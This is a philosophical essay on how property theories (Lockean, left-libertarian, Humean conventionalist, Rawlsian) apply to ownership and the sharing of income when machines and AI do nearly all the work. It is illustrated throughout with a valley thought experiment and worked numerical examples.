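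Furendal considers the objection that copying a website doesn't stop anyone else from copying it. Ada's fence left each of her neighbors with 9 fewer units a year. If she had only watched them gather and then sent her machines to unused land, they would each still have all 10. Under Nozick's proviso she would owe them nothing, because she would have left them as much knowledge as she found. On this view, a developer is like a company that builds a power plant on a river and sells the electricity while the water flows on to the next plant.

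A follower of Locke can add that developers do a lot of work. They clean and label the data, and they pay people to rate a model's answers so that it learns to give better ones. But the raters are in the position of Locke's servant, so the company gets the results of their work by contract and not through its own labor. And if work on common material earns title only to the value it adds, the developers' work doesn't settle who may claim the rest.

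Furendal answers the point about copying by arguing that the first companies took an opportunity latecomers won't have, because the commons will never again be so easy to exploit. By 2024, he says, leading companies had already used most of the good human text, and the main alternative, training models on the output of other models, risked *model collapse*, a decline in quality as errors build up. He adds that the commons has stopped renewing itself, because AI-generated pages are filling the web while the news sites that paid people to write well are losing their income.

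The supply of human text is finite. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032. But a shortage of new text hasn't stopped models from improving, as the rise in Remote Labor Index scores shows. Model collapse occurs when machine-made text *replaces* human text in each round of training, and Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that keeping the original human text prevents it. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the model's attempts and no one has to write out the solution. So Furendal's claim that the alternatives to human data lead to collapse no longer holds.

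His claim that access was unusually cheap has held up better. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that, within about a year, websites had barred AI crawlers from more than a quarter of the most important sources in one widely used training dataset. Contributions are also falling. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to similar forums where few people could use it. A company starting today would have to pay for some material that earlier companies took for free, although it could still download old copies of much of the web from public archives.

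But the people who lost this opportunity are mainly rival developers. Someone who posted holiday photos in 2012 was never going to train a model on the internet. Nozick distinguishes between losing the chance to appropriate a thing and losing the use of it. The public lost little when companies copied the forum, but it does lose something if the forum then empties and the local newspaper closes. That loss supports compensation for the damage, perhaps by paying for journalism and public archives, but not a claim to everything the models earn, which could be far more than the forum was ever worth.

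If models learn more and more from machine-made data, the part that people contributed will shrink with each generation, as Ada's labor did in her machines. Furendal suggests in a footnote that if the original data belonged to everyone, the data that later models generate arguably should too. This is accession again, with the public as the owner of the cow. It would solve the problem of dilution only if the public owned the original data as a farmer owns a cow, and a right to read, copy and learn from something isn't ownership of that kind.

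Furendal accepts that his argument supports sharing the gains but doesn't show that the public should run the companies. He defends public control on democratic grounds instead. A tax-funded basic income could satisfy the argument for sharing. He would rather have companies hand over some of their profits as shares in a public fund, because people resent taxes as confiscation but might see the fund's payments as dividends they were entitled to. He concedes that taxing land may be a more efficient way to raise the money, but objects that the value of land has no connection to the hardships of displaced workers. The two are connected in the valley, where Ada's neighbors are poor because of her fence.

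## Equal shares in the value of natural resources

*Left-libertarians* agree with Nozick that people fully own themselves, but they think everyone has an egalitarian claim on what nature provides. They therefore see a tax on land as a way to honor that claim, as well as an efficient way to raise money. Unlike believers in joint ownership, most of them would let Ada fence land without asking anyone, as long as she pays the others for it.

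On Vallentyne's account, full self-ownership is strong enough to include a right to sell control over your own body and immunity from taxes on having or using your own powers. A left-libertarian government therefore may not tax Ada for being a talented engineer, though it may charge her for holding 900 acres of land.

### A rent on what nobody made

The idea owes most to Henry George, an American journalist. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), he argued that landowners collect much of the gain from economic progress without doing anything for it, because nobody can make more land. He proposed letting them keep their land and buildings but taxing away the land's full annual rental value, and he thought this tax could replace all others.

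In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), the philosopher Hillel Steiner turned George's proposal into a theory of justice. Anyone who holds natural resources pays their *resource rent*, what they would fetch per year in competitive bidding, into a global fund, and the fund pays everyone in the world an equal share. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. People own themselves, so they own what they make by their own work.
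2. Nobody made natural resources.
3. So nobody has a stronger claim to the value of natural resources than anyone else.
4. When people have equally strong claims to something valuable, each should get an equal share of its value.
5. So whoever holds more than an equal share owes the others the difference.

Premise 3 would also be true if nobody had any claim at all, which is what Rothbard believed. Vallentyne argues against Nozick that even after Ada has compensated her neighbors for their losses, an exclusive right to the land is still worth something, and other people would pay for it. He sees no reason why she should get that value for nothing. Ada might answer that she doesn't need a reason to keep what nobody else owns. Premise 4 is therefore a principle of fairness that left-libertarians add to self-ownership and can't derive from it.

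### What Ada's land would fetch

The rent on Ada's 900 acres depends on what someone else would pay to use them. If only Ada has machines, the other bidders are gatherers. They could gather about 900 units a year from the land, and they would offer less than that because gathering takes work. The fund therefore collects at most about 900 units a year, or 9 for each of the 100 people.

Ada gets a share too, so her net payment is 891 units and she keeps 89,109. In this case she would owe the same amount under Nozick's proviso, even though equal shares sounds like a much more demanding standard.

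The result changes once other people have machines. A rival would offer up to what the land would yield with the rival's machines, minus what those machines cost to build and run:

| Best rival bidder | Yearly output on Ada's land | Yearly cost of machines | Rent | Each person's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gatherers | 900 | 0 | at most 900 | at most 9 |
| Someone with machines half as productive | 45,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 250 |
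| Someone with machines as good as Ada's | 90,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 500 |
| Anyone, because good machines cost almost nothing to copy | 90,000 | almost 0 | almost 90,000 | almost 900 |

In the last row, Ada has to pay nearly everything her machines make to outbid her rivals, and she ends up with about 900 units like everyone else. The earlier calculation that gave the land half of the output also assumed a competitive market, in which many machine owners could bid for the land.

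George anticipated the case in the last row. He imagined labor-saving inventions so perfect that production needed no work, and concluded that "rent would take everything" and that people without land would live at the landowners' mercy. His conclusion holds if machines are as easy to get as he supposed. In the first row, the opposite happens. If a landlord owned the 900 acres and Ada owned the only machines, she would need to offer only slightly more for the land than the gatherers would, and the landlord would get about 1 percent of the output.

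Ada therefore has a strong reason to keep her design secret. If good machines would otherwise cost almost nothing to copy, a patent that shut out every rival would cut each person's payment from almost 900 units to 9, even though the land would be just as fertile. A government that ran the fund and granted the patent would give away 99 percent of the fund's income. George opposed patents for a different reason, which was that they stop people from using discoveries they might have made themselves.

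### When the machine is scarcer than the land

Equal shares in resource rent work badly when land is cheap and machines are scarce. An AI company might occupy one rented building and earn billions from a model nobody else can match. It would owe rent on its site and on the minerals and radio frequencies it used, but none on its lead over its competitors. The rent could stay small for as long as that lead lasted.

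Under Steiner's theory, the machines could eventually go into the fund. He argues that dead people have no rights, so nobody has a natural right to leave property to heirs, and estates become unowned again and go into the fund. Ada's machines would go there too if she still owned them when she died. But Steiner has no objection to gifts between the living, so she could give the machines away before then, and they could stay out of the fund for generations if later owners did the same.

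Vallentyne describes a tax that would apply immediately. In addition to the rent, people who appropriate resources could owe up to 100 percent of any remaining benefit they get from doing so. Ada's remaining benefit is about 89,100 units. A 90 percent tax on that would bring the fund to 81,090 units including the rent, or about 811 per person, even though no rival had machines.

A tax that took the whole benefit would leave landholders no reason to use their land well, so Vallentyne would set the rate to raise the most revenue after administrative costs. Where production depends on a farmer's effort, that rate might be fairly low. Machines don't work less when their owner's income falls, so Ada's rate could be much higher, although she would still need some reason to keep them running.

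This tax has a loophole that machines make much larger. Vallentyne allows people to use unclaimed resources for free if they exclude nobody. Ada could take down her fence and send the machines to harvest all 1,000 acres before her neighbors woke up. She would have appropriated no land, and her neighbors would still be free to gather there, but nothing would be left. Under the most permissive version of common use, she only has to avoid violating anyone's body, so she would owe neither rent nor tax. Vallentyne mentions a stricter version that would stop someone from occupying the only source of water. To close the loophole, it would also have to stop people from using machines to take everything before others can.

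### Equal money or equal opportunity

Steiner would pay everyone the same amount. Michael Otsuka, another left-libertarian philosopher, objects that the same amount of land or money does much less for a person who is ill or disabled. In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), he argues that people may take natural resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to have an equally advantageous share, meaning one that gives them an equal opportunity for well-being.

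Otsuka imagines an island where most people are able-bodied and a few are too disabled to grow food. The disabled people receive all the beaches, and the others receive the farmland. The able-bodied people want to swim, so they trade food for access to the beaches. Nobody forces the able-bodied people to work for others or taxes their wages, yet the disabled people live as well as they do. This outcome depends on luck, because the farmers could refuse to trade if they didn't care for swimming.

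Vallentyne likewise wants people's opportunities for a good life to be as equal as possible. Suppose the valley's fund has 900 units and ten people each need medical treatment that costs 30 units. Steiner would give each of the 100 people 9 units, which doesn't cover the treatment. A fund that aimed at equal opportunity could spend 300 units on treatment first and then pay everyone 6 units.

Full automation would remove one reason for preferring Otsuka's version. If nobody earned anything by working, being unable to work wouldn't make a person poorer. But illness, pain and different needs would remain, so equal payments would still leave some people with much worse lives than others.

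### Jobs as assets to share

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs extends the idea of equal shares from natural resources to jobs. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he observes that a good job often pays more than is needed to fill it. Employers may pay extra to keep reliable staff, and unions or minimum wages may prevent the unemployed from offering to work for less. People who have jobs then hold a scarce asset, just as Ada holds scarce land, and the part of their wages that comes from this scarcity resembles rent.

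Van Parijs imagines giving everyone an equal, tradable claim to the available jobs. People who wanted to work more would buy claims from people who wanted to work less. In practice, a government could get a similar result by taxing wages and paying everyone a basic income.

Suppose the valley has an ordinary economy in which each job pays 10 units a year, and machines gradually replace the workers. As jobs become scarcer, people become willing to work for less:

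| Jobs for 100 people | Wage at which jobs and job seekers would match | Scarcity premium per job | Total premium | Each person's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 6 | 4 | 320 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 3 | 7 | 350 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 9 | 180 | 1.8 |
| 0 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

The fund grows slightly at first, because the remaining jobs are more valuable. Then it shrinks and disappears, just when everybody needs it. Automation also removes the most common objection to Van Parijs's proposal, which is that people who choose to surf all day would live off people who work. Nobody would be working.

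Van Parijs counts gifts and inheritances, as well as jobs, among the assets people receive through luck, so he would tax the machines when Ada passed them on, even during her lifetime. This closes the gap in Steiner's version, but Ada would still keep the machines' output for as long as she owned them.

His reasoning about jobs might cover Ada as well. She would happily run the machines for far less than 90,000 units, so most of what she gets is a premium for being the only person who has them. If getting a good job is partly luck, being five years ahead of the next inventor may be too. But this argument goes well beyond natural resources, and if luck justifies sharing, it is hard to explain why people should keep what they earn from lucky talents.

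### Whether self-ownership settles anything

Fried (2004), in *Left-Libertarianism*, objects that owning yourself doesn't imply any definite set of rights. Property lawyers learned in the early twentieth century that calling someone an "owner" reveals little about that person's rights, because someone can give away many of them and still be called the owner. If a landowner has the right to run a meat-rendering plant, the neighbors have no power to stop the smell. Someone has to decide whose interests should come first, and the concept of ownership doesn't settle the question. So Fried doubts that self-ownership can determine, for example, whether a government may tax wages.

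Fried also argues that the idea of fairness left-libertarians use to defend equal shares threatens to turn their view into ordinary egalitarianism. If it is unfair for Ada to profit from land she didn't make, someone could say the same about intelligence she didn't make. Fried notes how much the results vary between versions of left-libertarianism. A land tax that compensated existing landowners would probably change little in the United States, while the broadest versions would be at least as egalitarian as Rawls's theory.

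Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka replied to Fried in 2005. They argued that self-ownership has a definite core, even if it leaves details such as compensation open. That core is the fullest control over one's own body that is compatible with everyone else having the same control. According to Vallentyne's survey, this rules out, for example, torturing innocent people, forcing them to work or taxing them merely for existing, however much doing so would promote equality.

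That answers Fried about bodies but not about income. Automation makes part of the income problem less important, because it hardly matters whether self-ownership forbids taxes on wages if there are no wages. But it makes the other part worse, because left-libertarians who agree completely about self-ownership could award each of Ada's neighbors 9 units or 811, depending on whether they tax only the rent or also the benefit.

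The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks left-libertarians should give up self-ownership. In "Self-Ownership and World Ownership" (2010), he calls it an extreme doctrine. If I fully own myself, nobody may make me throw a rope to a drowning stranger, even if it would take me only ten seconds. He also sees more tension than Otsuka does between owning oneself and sharing the world equally. People who care about self-ownership presumably want real freedom to live as they choose, and a division of land that pushes the able-bodied into growing food for others may leave them less of it.

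Otsuka already defends something weaker than full self-ownership. Vallentyne concludes that egalitarians should keep a robust right to control one's own body but drop full immunity from taxes. Weakening self-ownership in this way seems the right response to Arneson, and automation makes it easier to accept. If one of Ada's machines could pull the stranger out of the water, requiring her to send it wouldn't force anybody to work. The remaining hard cases involve things only a human body can supply, such as a rare type of blood.

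### Who gets a share

Dividing wealth into equal shares requires deciding who gets one, and any list of people alive today is soon out of date. Suppose good machines are almost free, and the fund sells Ada's land once instead of renting it out. With interest at 5 percent, land that brings in 90,000 units a year would sell for about 1.8 million. Each of the 100 people would get 18,000 units, and their grandchildren would get nothing unless someone had saved for them. Vallentyne therefore favors charging rent, so that every generation receives the land's current value.

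The United States faced the problem of how to include later generations when Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives in 1971. It transferred about 44 million acres to corporations and gave shares in them to the Natives then alive. Children born after that had to inherit shares or wait for the existing shareholders to vote to include them, as shareholders in several of the corporations have since done.

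Newcomers cause the same problem more quickly. If another 100 people moved into the valley, each share would fall from 900 units to 450, and the original residents might want to pay themselves more. Alaska tried this with a plan to pay residents $50 from its oil money for every year they had lived there since statehood, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. In Steiner's global fund, migrants already have a share before they move, so only births reduce everyone's payment.

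Some philosophers would make parents bear that cost. Eric Rakowski argued in *Equal Justice* (1991) that people who choose to have children should provide their shares, so that nobody else loses by the decision. But a child with nine siblings would then start life with much less than an only child, through no choice of her own.

Rakowski's rule looks better for AI systems that can copy themselves. In his survey, Vallentyne assumes for simplicity that everyone with moral standing is an agent capable of rational choice, and sets aside children and animals. By that test, a capable AI system might qualify before a newborn baby. If 9,900 copies of one system joined the valley's 100 people, each claimant would get 9 units, the same as when Ada had the only machines, and the copies together would collect 89,100 units.

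Requiring all copies of one system to share a single payment would prevent this, but copies can have different experiences and come to want different things, as human twins do. Splitting one share among 9,900 independent beings would then be hard to defend. Under Rakowski's rule, whoever makes a copy must first give it a full share. That would protect both the people and the copies, but it would make copying expensive.

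### Whether people may sell their shares

Equal shares can become very unequal if people sell them. Suppose each person in the valley receives 900 units a year and may sell the right to future payments for 9,000 units, or ten years' worth. One buyer lives on what she gathers and spends all her payments on other people's shares. She needs ten years to buy the first and five to buy the second, and after about 45 years she owns 50 of the 100 shares. If shares belong to living people and end when they die, each new generation starts again with equal shares. But that protection would weaken as people lived longer, and it would disappear if nobody died of old age.

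*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applies a version of equal shares to space. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and people then divide up resources far beyond the solar system. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the group moved this material to an epilogue and a supplement because auctions for galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington.

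Under the plan, people receive tickets to space resources and may sell those tickets. A reader commenting on the launch post, *AI 2040 Plan A*, puts the expected value of a ticket at a ten-billionth of everything humanity could reach. If that includes 20 billion galaxies, a common estimate, each person gets the equivalent of two galaxies.

Some people would be eager to buy more than an equal share. Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, founder of the investment firm Situational Awareness, says he is saving to buy galaxies. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the idea that today's shares in AI companies will be tradable for moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination about what superintelligence would change. But if property survives, the rules for selling it will matter a great deal.

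Critics of the plan object that free sales would turn wealth from before superintelligence into permanent control of space. If minds run on computers, that control could even affect how long people live, because running a mind takes energy and matter. A person with a thousand galaxies could live far longer than a person with one. The critics would therefore make the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. Russia's experience in the 1990s supports the worry. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group ended up controlling much of the country's industry.

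The reader who commented on the launch post doubts that this would happen with galaxies, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of ticket holders. Sellers would also be less desperate than many Russians were, since the plan, according to Astral Codex Ten, includes a citizen's dividend that reaches $1.6 million per person a year by 2035. But a small minority of sellers is enough to create enormous fortunes. If a tenth of 8 billion people sold their tickets to a thousand buyers, each buyer would hold 800,000 of them. The other nine tenths of humanity would still have their own tickets and their independence, though they would be much poorer than the buyers.

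A ban on sales has precedents. Congress barred Alaska Natives from selling their shares in the new corporations for 20 years, and before that period ended it extended the ban for each corporation until that corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. But a ban prevents people from making trades they want, such as swapping a galaxy they will never visit for a house by the sea. It is also hard to defend for left-libertarians who accept full self-ownership, which includes a right to sell control over one's own body. It would be strange if a person could sell that but not a share in an asteroid. Someone who accepts only partial self-ownership, as Vallentyne recommends, can restrict both kinds of sale to keep people from ending up in someone else's power.

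Rent would avoid permanent titles on Earth, but it would not work over very large distances. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so its holder could not usefully pay a yearly rent to anyone here. Equal shares in distant space would have to be shares of the resources themselves, and somebody would have to enforce them there. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) quotes the plan's supplement on one way to do this, which is to put a superintelligent AI system on every colonizing probe to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others.

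Forethought supports the idea only if strong guarantees can confine the system to a narrow set of rules, and warns that a bad set of rules could become permanent. It suggests that the system might also collect taxes, and that legitimate authorities should be able to update its rules. Those powers matter for the dispute over selling. On Earth, a later government can tax a great fortune or break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil. If the system protects every purchase and nobody can overrule it or change its rules, a mistaken sale will be permanent.

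## Property as a convention, and whether incentives still support it

Conventionalists think property exists only because people follow rules that create it, just as a goal exists in football only because the game has rules. They reject the idea, which left-libertarians and their opponents mostly share, that people have some claims to things before any society makes rules about them. If conventionalists are right, automation can't destroy anyone's natural title to what they make, because nobody ever had one. Ada and her neighbors then have to ask which rules to adopt now that machines do the work.

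### How rules of possession arise

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic account of property as a convention in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He writes that nobody can steal the satisfactions of another person's mind, and that an attacker who injures someone's body can't use its strength himself. But a thief can use a stolen coat as well as its owner could, and there are never enough such goods for everyone. Without rules, people would constantly fight over them, because people care most about themselves, their families and their friends.

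Hume thinks people solve this problem without a contract. I notice that I do better by leaving your things alone if you leave mine alone, you notice the same, and each of us comes to rely on the other. He compares this to two men who row a boat in time without having promised to. Languages and money develop in the same gradual way. It makes sense to call something property, or to call taking it unjust, only after such a convention exists.

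The convention also has to settle who owns what. According to Hume's *Of the rules, which determine property*, people at first keep what they already have, and later they recognize first possession, long possession, accession and inheritance. Hume grants that most of these rules serve the public interest, but suspects that imagination does more to determine them. A person who lands on a small desert island counts as the owner of all of it, but on an island the size of Great Britain would own only the part they occupied. Hume also rejects labor-mixing, because labor only alters a thing, which connects it to the worker in our minds. Ada's ownership of her machines connects her to their output too, so Hume's theory could give her the 90,000 units even if she never worked.

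People have a reason to follow property rules even when a particular result is bad. Returning a fortune to a miser may do no good, but everyone benefits from living where people return what they owe. In a large society, Hume adds, people easily overlook this benefit. They still disapprove of theft because they sympathize with its victims, and upbringing and concern for reputation strengthen this disapproval.

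But he also says that every individual must gain from the system as a whole. Ada's neighbors had 10 units each before the fence and have 1 now. They may still be better off than in a war of all against all, but the valley was not at war when they gathered freely. So although they have good reason to want some rules, they have little reason to want the current ones.

Ada may have no reason to agree on rules with them. Hume's rowers need each other, but someone with a motor doesn't need another rower. In *Of Justice* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says we should treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing against our will. People whose work nobody needs could end up in much the same position. This is a strong reason not to base property on mutual advantage alone. Hume's appeal to sympathy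 gives a better basis, since people don't have to be useful or dangerous to receive sympathy.

He also thought that great abundance would make property pointless. Nobody would claim a thing they could easily replace, which is why people leave air in common. The valley produces 90 times as much as before, but its property rules still matter a great deal because the fence keeps the neighbors from taking what it produces.

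### Whether Ada owns her income before tax

The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002) that tax laws help to determine what a person owns in the first place. On their view, a worker who earns $50,000 and pays $15,000 in tax is mistaken if she thinks the government has taken $15,000 of her money.

*The Myth of Pretax Income*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, summarizes one version of their argument. Without taxes there would be no government, without government there would be anarchy, and under anarchy nobody would have an income, so income before tax is zero. This version may fail for Ada, whose machines might guard the fence and keep producing without any government. But she would then only possess the output, and her ability to defend it would not give the 99 a duty to respect her possession.

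Wendt, in *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions* (2023), finds a stronger argument in the book:

1. Once a society has property conventions, they at least partly determine what people are morally entitled to.
2. Tax laws are among those conventions.
3. So taxation as such does not infringe people's moral entitlements.

Suppose the valley adopts a law under which Ada keeps 10,000 units and everyone else gets the other 80,000. By this argument, the law doesn't take 80,000 units from her, because they were never hers. The law could still be a bad one. Murphy and Nagel want people to judge the whole system of property and taxes together, instead of treating income before tax as the fair starting point.

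Defenders of natural rights reply that the government's help in producing income doesn't entitle it to take that income. Huemer (2017), in *Is Wealth Redistribution a Rights Violation?*, imagines someone who forces you to buy yarn. You knit it into sweaters and sell them at a profit, and he keeps making you buy more. You would never have earned the money without his yarn, but he still violates your rights each time he takes some of it. A conventionalist can answer that the example assumes the money is yours. Yet most people would also object if someone snatched a sweater from its knitter in a place with no laws. The example is convincing largely because you did the knitting, so it gives much less support to Ada's claim to things that no one made.

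In a critical review, *Myth of Ownership / Myth of Government*, Schoenblum (2003) objects that Murphy and Nagel credit the government with all the wealth it helps to create, although the law would have nothing to protect if individuals produced nothing. Crediting the government this way is the same mistake as Locke's subtraction. The objection counts against anyone who thinks that taxes are the government's fee for its contribution, but Wendt's version of the argument doesn't depend on that view.

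Schoenblum's other, more serious objection is that if nobody is entitled to any income before the law assigns it, nothing seems to limit what a government may take. A legislature could take everything an unpopular family owns, or give Ada the entire valley, and nobody could object that the law violated their property rights.

Conventionalists can still condemn such laws as cruel or unfair. Hume mentions countries where women could own nothing. A woman there could object that the law treated her as an inferior, and she wouldn't have to claim a natural right to any particular field. But it seems a bad property law can also wrong people *as owners*, and Wendt explains how. He argues that there is a moral reason to have property conventions at all, which sets a standard for what owners should be entitled to. Ordinary taxes meet the standard, but excessive taxes infringe entitlements that don't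 come entirely from convention. If the reason for having property applies to everyone, Ada's neighbors can appeal to it too, since a convention that leaves them almost nothing does little for them.

### What private property is good for

If people choose the rules of property, the effects of those rules matter. Defenders of private property say it rewards effort, saving and risk-taking, directs resources to uses people value, and reveals information.

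Hume's defence of property relies heavily on effort. In *Of Justice*, he says people should keep whatever their skill and industry produce, because this encourages both. He admits that an equal division of nature's gifts could provide everyone with necessities and most comforts, and that when we depart from equality we "rob the poor of more satisfaction than we add to the rich". But he thinks differences in skill and industry would soon upset an equal division, and that suppressing those qualities would make everyone poor. He also thinks enforcing equality would require constant inspections and tyrannical power.

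Without human work, most of this defense of inequality disappears. The 99 can't work harder in the hope of earning what Ada has, and the machines don't slow down if she gets less. The danger of tyranny remains, and so does the need to encourage people to invent the machines, since fewer would try if they expected to lose all the gains. But few inventors would give up because they expected to earn a thousand times their old income instead of nine thousand times.

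Saving still matters after work ends, because someone has to use part of the output to build and replace machines. Suppose a new machine costs Ada 100 units and adds 50 a year, of which 10 go to upkeep, so she earns 40 percent a year. A 90 percent tax on the 40 units would leave her 4, and she might prefer to consume the 100 units instead. But if she may deduct the price of the machine from her taxable income, her tax bill falls by 90 units. The machine then costs her only 10 and earns her 4 a year, the same 40 percent as without the tax. A high tax on income from machines therefore need not reduce the rate of return on adding another.

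Savers sometimes argue that taxing investment income discourages saving and is also unfair, because when two people earn the same wages, the one who saves pays more tax than the one who spends everything at once. *Misled by Property*, a paper on Murphy and Nagel's treatment of this argument, contends that justifications for property bear only tangentially on whether taxes are just. The argument also depends on both people having something to save, and Ada's neighbors can't save much of a single unit.

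Similarly, someone has to risk trying machines that may not work, and investors will want a larger payoff when they might lose everything. But Ada can lose 1,000 units without noticing, whereas a neighbor with 1 unit can't take any risk. If ventures need many backers with different ideas, that is a reason to spread wealth more widely.

The other two functions, directing resources and revealing information, never depended on human labor. Hume saw that first possession often gives things to people who have little use for them, and that trade by consent moves those things to others without a fight. Prices guide this process. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who can easily use something else do so without knowing why.

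Goldstein and Salib argue that AI won't make prices obsolete. Computers can help a central planner combine information, but the planner has to get it first. Much of it is what the economist Friedrich Hayek called tacit knowledge, which people have but can't readily put into words. A woman may not know how much she values a quieter flat until she sees one for $200 more a month. On a stronger version of Hayek's view, the information doesn't exist until she faces that choice.

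Automation removes part of the information argument, since nobody needs to learn what a machinist knows about a lathe once machines run the lathes. People's knowledge of what they want still matters, but prices reflect what people want only when they have money to spend, and the 99 can reveal very little with 1 unit each. The argument therefore supports giving everyone something to spend more than it supports letting Ada keep everything.

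### Efficient trade from any starting point

Economists call an outcome *Pareto efficient* if nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Two theorems show that, under standard assumptions, competitive markets produce such outcomes and can reach any efficient outcome if people start with suitable holdings. Goldstein and Salib conclude that even a superintelligent planner couldn't in principle do better than a market that works well, although it might achieve the same result more cheaply.

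Many very unequal outcomes are efficient. Suppose the valley has one dose of a medicine. A neighbor needs it to survive and offers his whole income of 1 unit, while Ada offers 5 units to cure her dog's cough. The dog gets the medicine, and the result is efficient because any change would make Ada worse off. If each person started with 901 units, the neighbor would outbid her, and that would be efficient too. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, similarly write that a free market in which work no longer pays and people without assets starve would be efficient in purely economic terms and "incredibly cruel".

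Goldstein and Salib accept that willingness to pay is a poor measure of welfare when some people are much richer than others, which is one reason they support redistribution. They also expect AI to make bargaining so easy that markets correct most wasteful allocations. If so, the main question left is who starts with what. As with claims in space, their defense of trade gives no reason to prefer one starting distribution over another. It also assumes competition, which wouldn't exist if one person owned all the machines.

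Once nobody works, taxes can no longer discourage work, though they may still discourage saving. Using them to create a fairer starting point would therefore do less economic harm.

### Sharing income as work disappears

Korinek and Juelfs ask how an ideal planner would divide work and income as machines improve. They assume that people value consumption and leisure, that each additional unit of either is worth less than the one before, and that everyone needs a minimum to survive. People differ in how much they can produce. The planner knows these differences, controls all output and gives everyone's welfare equal weight.

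Consumption comes out equal. If one person had more than another, moving a unit from the richer person to the poorer one would help the poorer person more than it hurt the richer one, so the planner would keep moving units until everyone had the same amount. Work does not come out equal. The planner gives person *i* work only if

$$w_i F_\ell \, u'(\bar{c}-c_0) > v'(1)$$

Here $w_i$ is the person's productivity, $F_\ell$ is what an additional unit of effective labor adds to output, and $u'$ is the value of a little more consumption when everyone has $\bar{c}$ and needs $c_0$ to survive. On the right, $v'(1)$ is the value of the first bit of leisure a person gives up. As machines make everyone richer, extra consumption is worth less to them, so the left side falls. The least productive people stop working first, because their work adds the least to output but their leisure is worth as much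 as anyone else's.

In a simple case with no survival minimum, another unit is worth 1 divided by what a person already has. If $F_\ell$ is 1 and $v'(1)$ is one half, a person should work only if a full year's work would produce more than half of what each person consumes. Gatherers who could produce 10 units would stop once everyone had 20. With 900 units each, only someone who could produce more than 450 would still work. If the machines needed Ada's ten minutes of instructions every morning, she would have to give them and would receive the same 900 units as everyone else. Productive people are slightly worse off in this model, because they consume the same amount and have less leisure.

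Korinek and Juelfs also calculate how much weight a planner would have to give each person's welfare to justify a given level of inequality. Americans near the top of the distribution consume about four times as much as those near the bottom. If the value of another unit falls with the square of a person's consumption, a planner who chose this gap would have to give the richer person's welfare 16 times as much weight. By the same formula, a planner who gave Ada 90,000 units and a neighbor 1 would have to give Ada's welfare 8.1 billion times as much weight.

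The planner lets people keep working if they enjoy their jobs enough, even if they produce nothing. Work can also benefit others, for example by building friendships and political stability, which might justify a subsidy. Korinek and Juelfs expect that society could eventually find better ways to provide these benefits. They therefore favor an unconditional basic income once human labor no longer pays enough to live on, with more of the revenue coming from land and other sources besides wages.

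Korinek and Juelfs argue that a complete set of insurance markets would produce the same result as an egalitarian planner. If people could have bought insurance before knowing whether they would be born as Ada or as one of her neighbors, they would have insured against being a neighbor. Nobody can buy such a policy, so Korinek and Juelfs see public benefits as a partial substitute. This gives people who like markets a reason to support redistribution, though someone who thinks Ada is entitled to her good luck can deny that insurance nobody bought obliges her to pay anything.

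Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that their ideal case leaves out incentives and hidden information. A real planner can't see how productive people are, and talented people who expected equal pay might hide their talents. That problem shrinks as people work less. But the model also takes the number of machines as given, so it can't show how much of their income owners must keep to replace old machines and build new ones. Equal consumption is the right way to divide a fixed output among people whose welfare counts equally, and any departure from it needs a reason, such as saving.

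### AI as part of society's basic institutions

Rawls, whose difference principle Cohen preferred to Nozick's proviso, argued that principles of justice apply to a society's *basic structure*, meaning its main institutions and how they fit together. He included the legal forms of property, so his principles cover Ada's title. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that these principles also cover many AI systems.

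Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, gives two reasons. First, many transactions that are each acceptable can add up to inequalities so large that some people have to take whatever terms the rich offer. Institutions must counteract this, and AI systems that decide who gets credit, insurance or welfare now affect whether they do. Second, these systems deeply affect people's prospects, as when they help courts decide who gets bail. His examples are systems that make decisions about people, but both reasons apply at least as strongly to machines that produce nearly everything.

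He concludes that the difference principle applies to such systems, so their design should leave the worst-off people as well off as possible. This allows some inequality. Ada could keep 20,000 units if she would otherwise shut the machines down and nobody else could run them, because each neighbor would then get about 708 units instead of nothing from the machines. But if the machines would run just as well without her, she would get no more than anyone else. Rawls's principle used to permit high pay for people whose work benefited everyone, and Ada's threat to stop the machines is a much less attractive reason to pay her.

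Gabriel also argues that companies may not build whatever they like, even if the government redistributes the money afterward. Rawls wanted institutions to distribute several goods fairly, including income and the social basis of self-respect, and a check may not restore the latter to someone whom a badly designed system has treated as worthless. Gabriel therefore wants justice to guide the design of AI systems from the start, and he suggests that people should have a chance to influence decisions about a technology that affects them deeply enough. Ada's neighbors could claim a say in what her machines do even if each of them already received 901 units a year.

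## Ownership as power over other people

Suppose Ada gives in and shares the valley's output equally. Nobody is poor any longer. But Ada still decides what the machines make and where they work, and she can shut them down.

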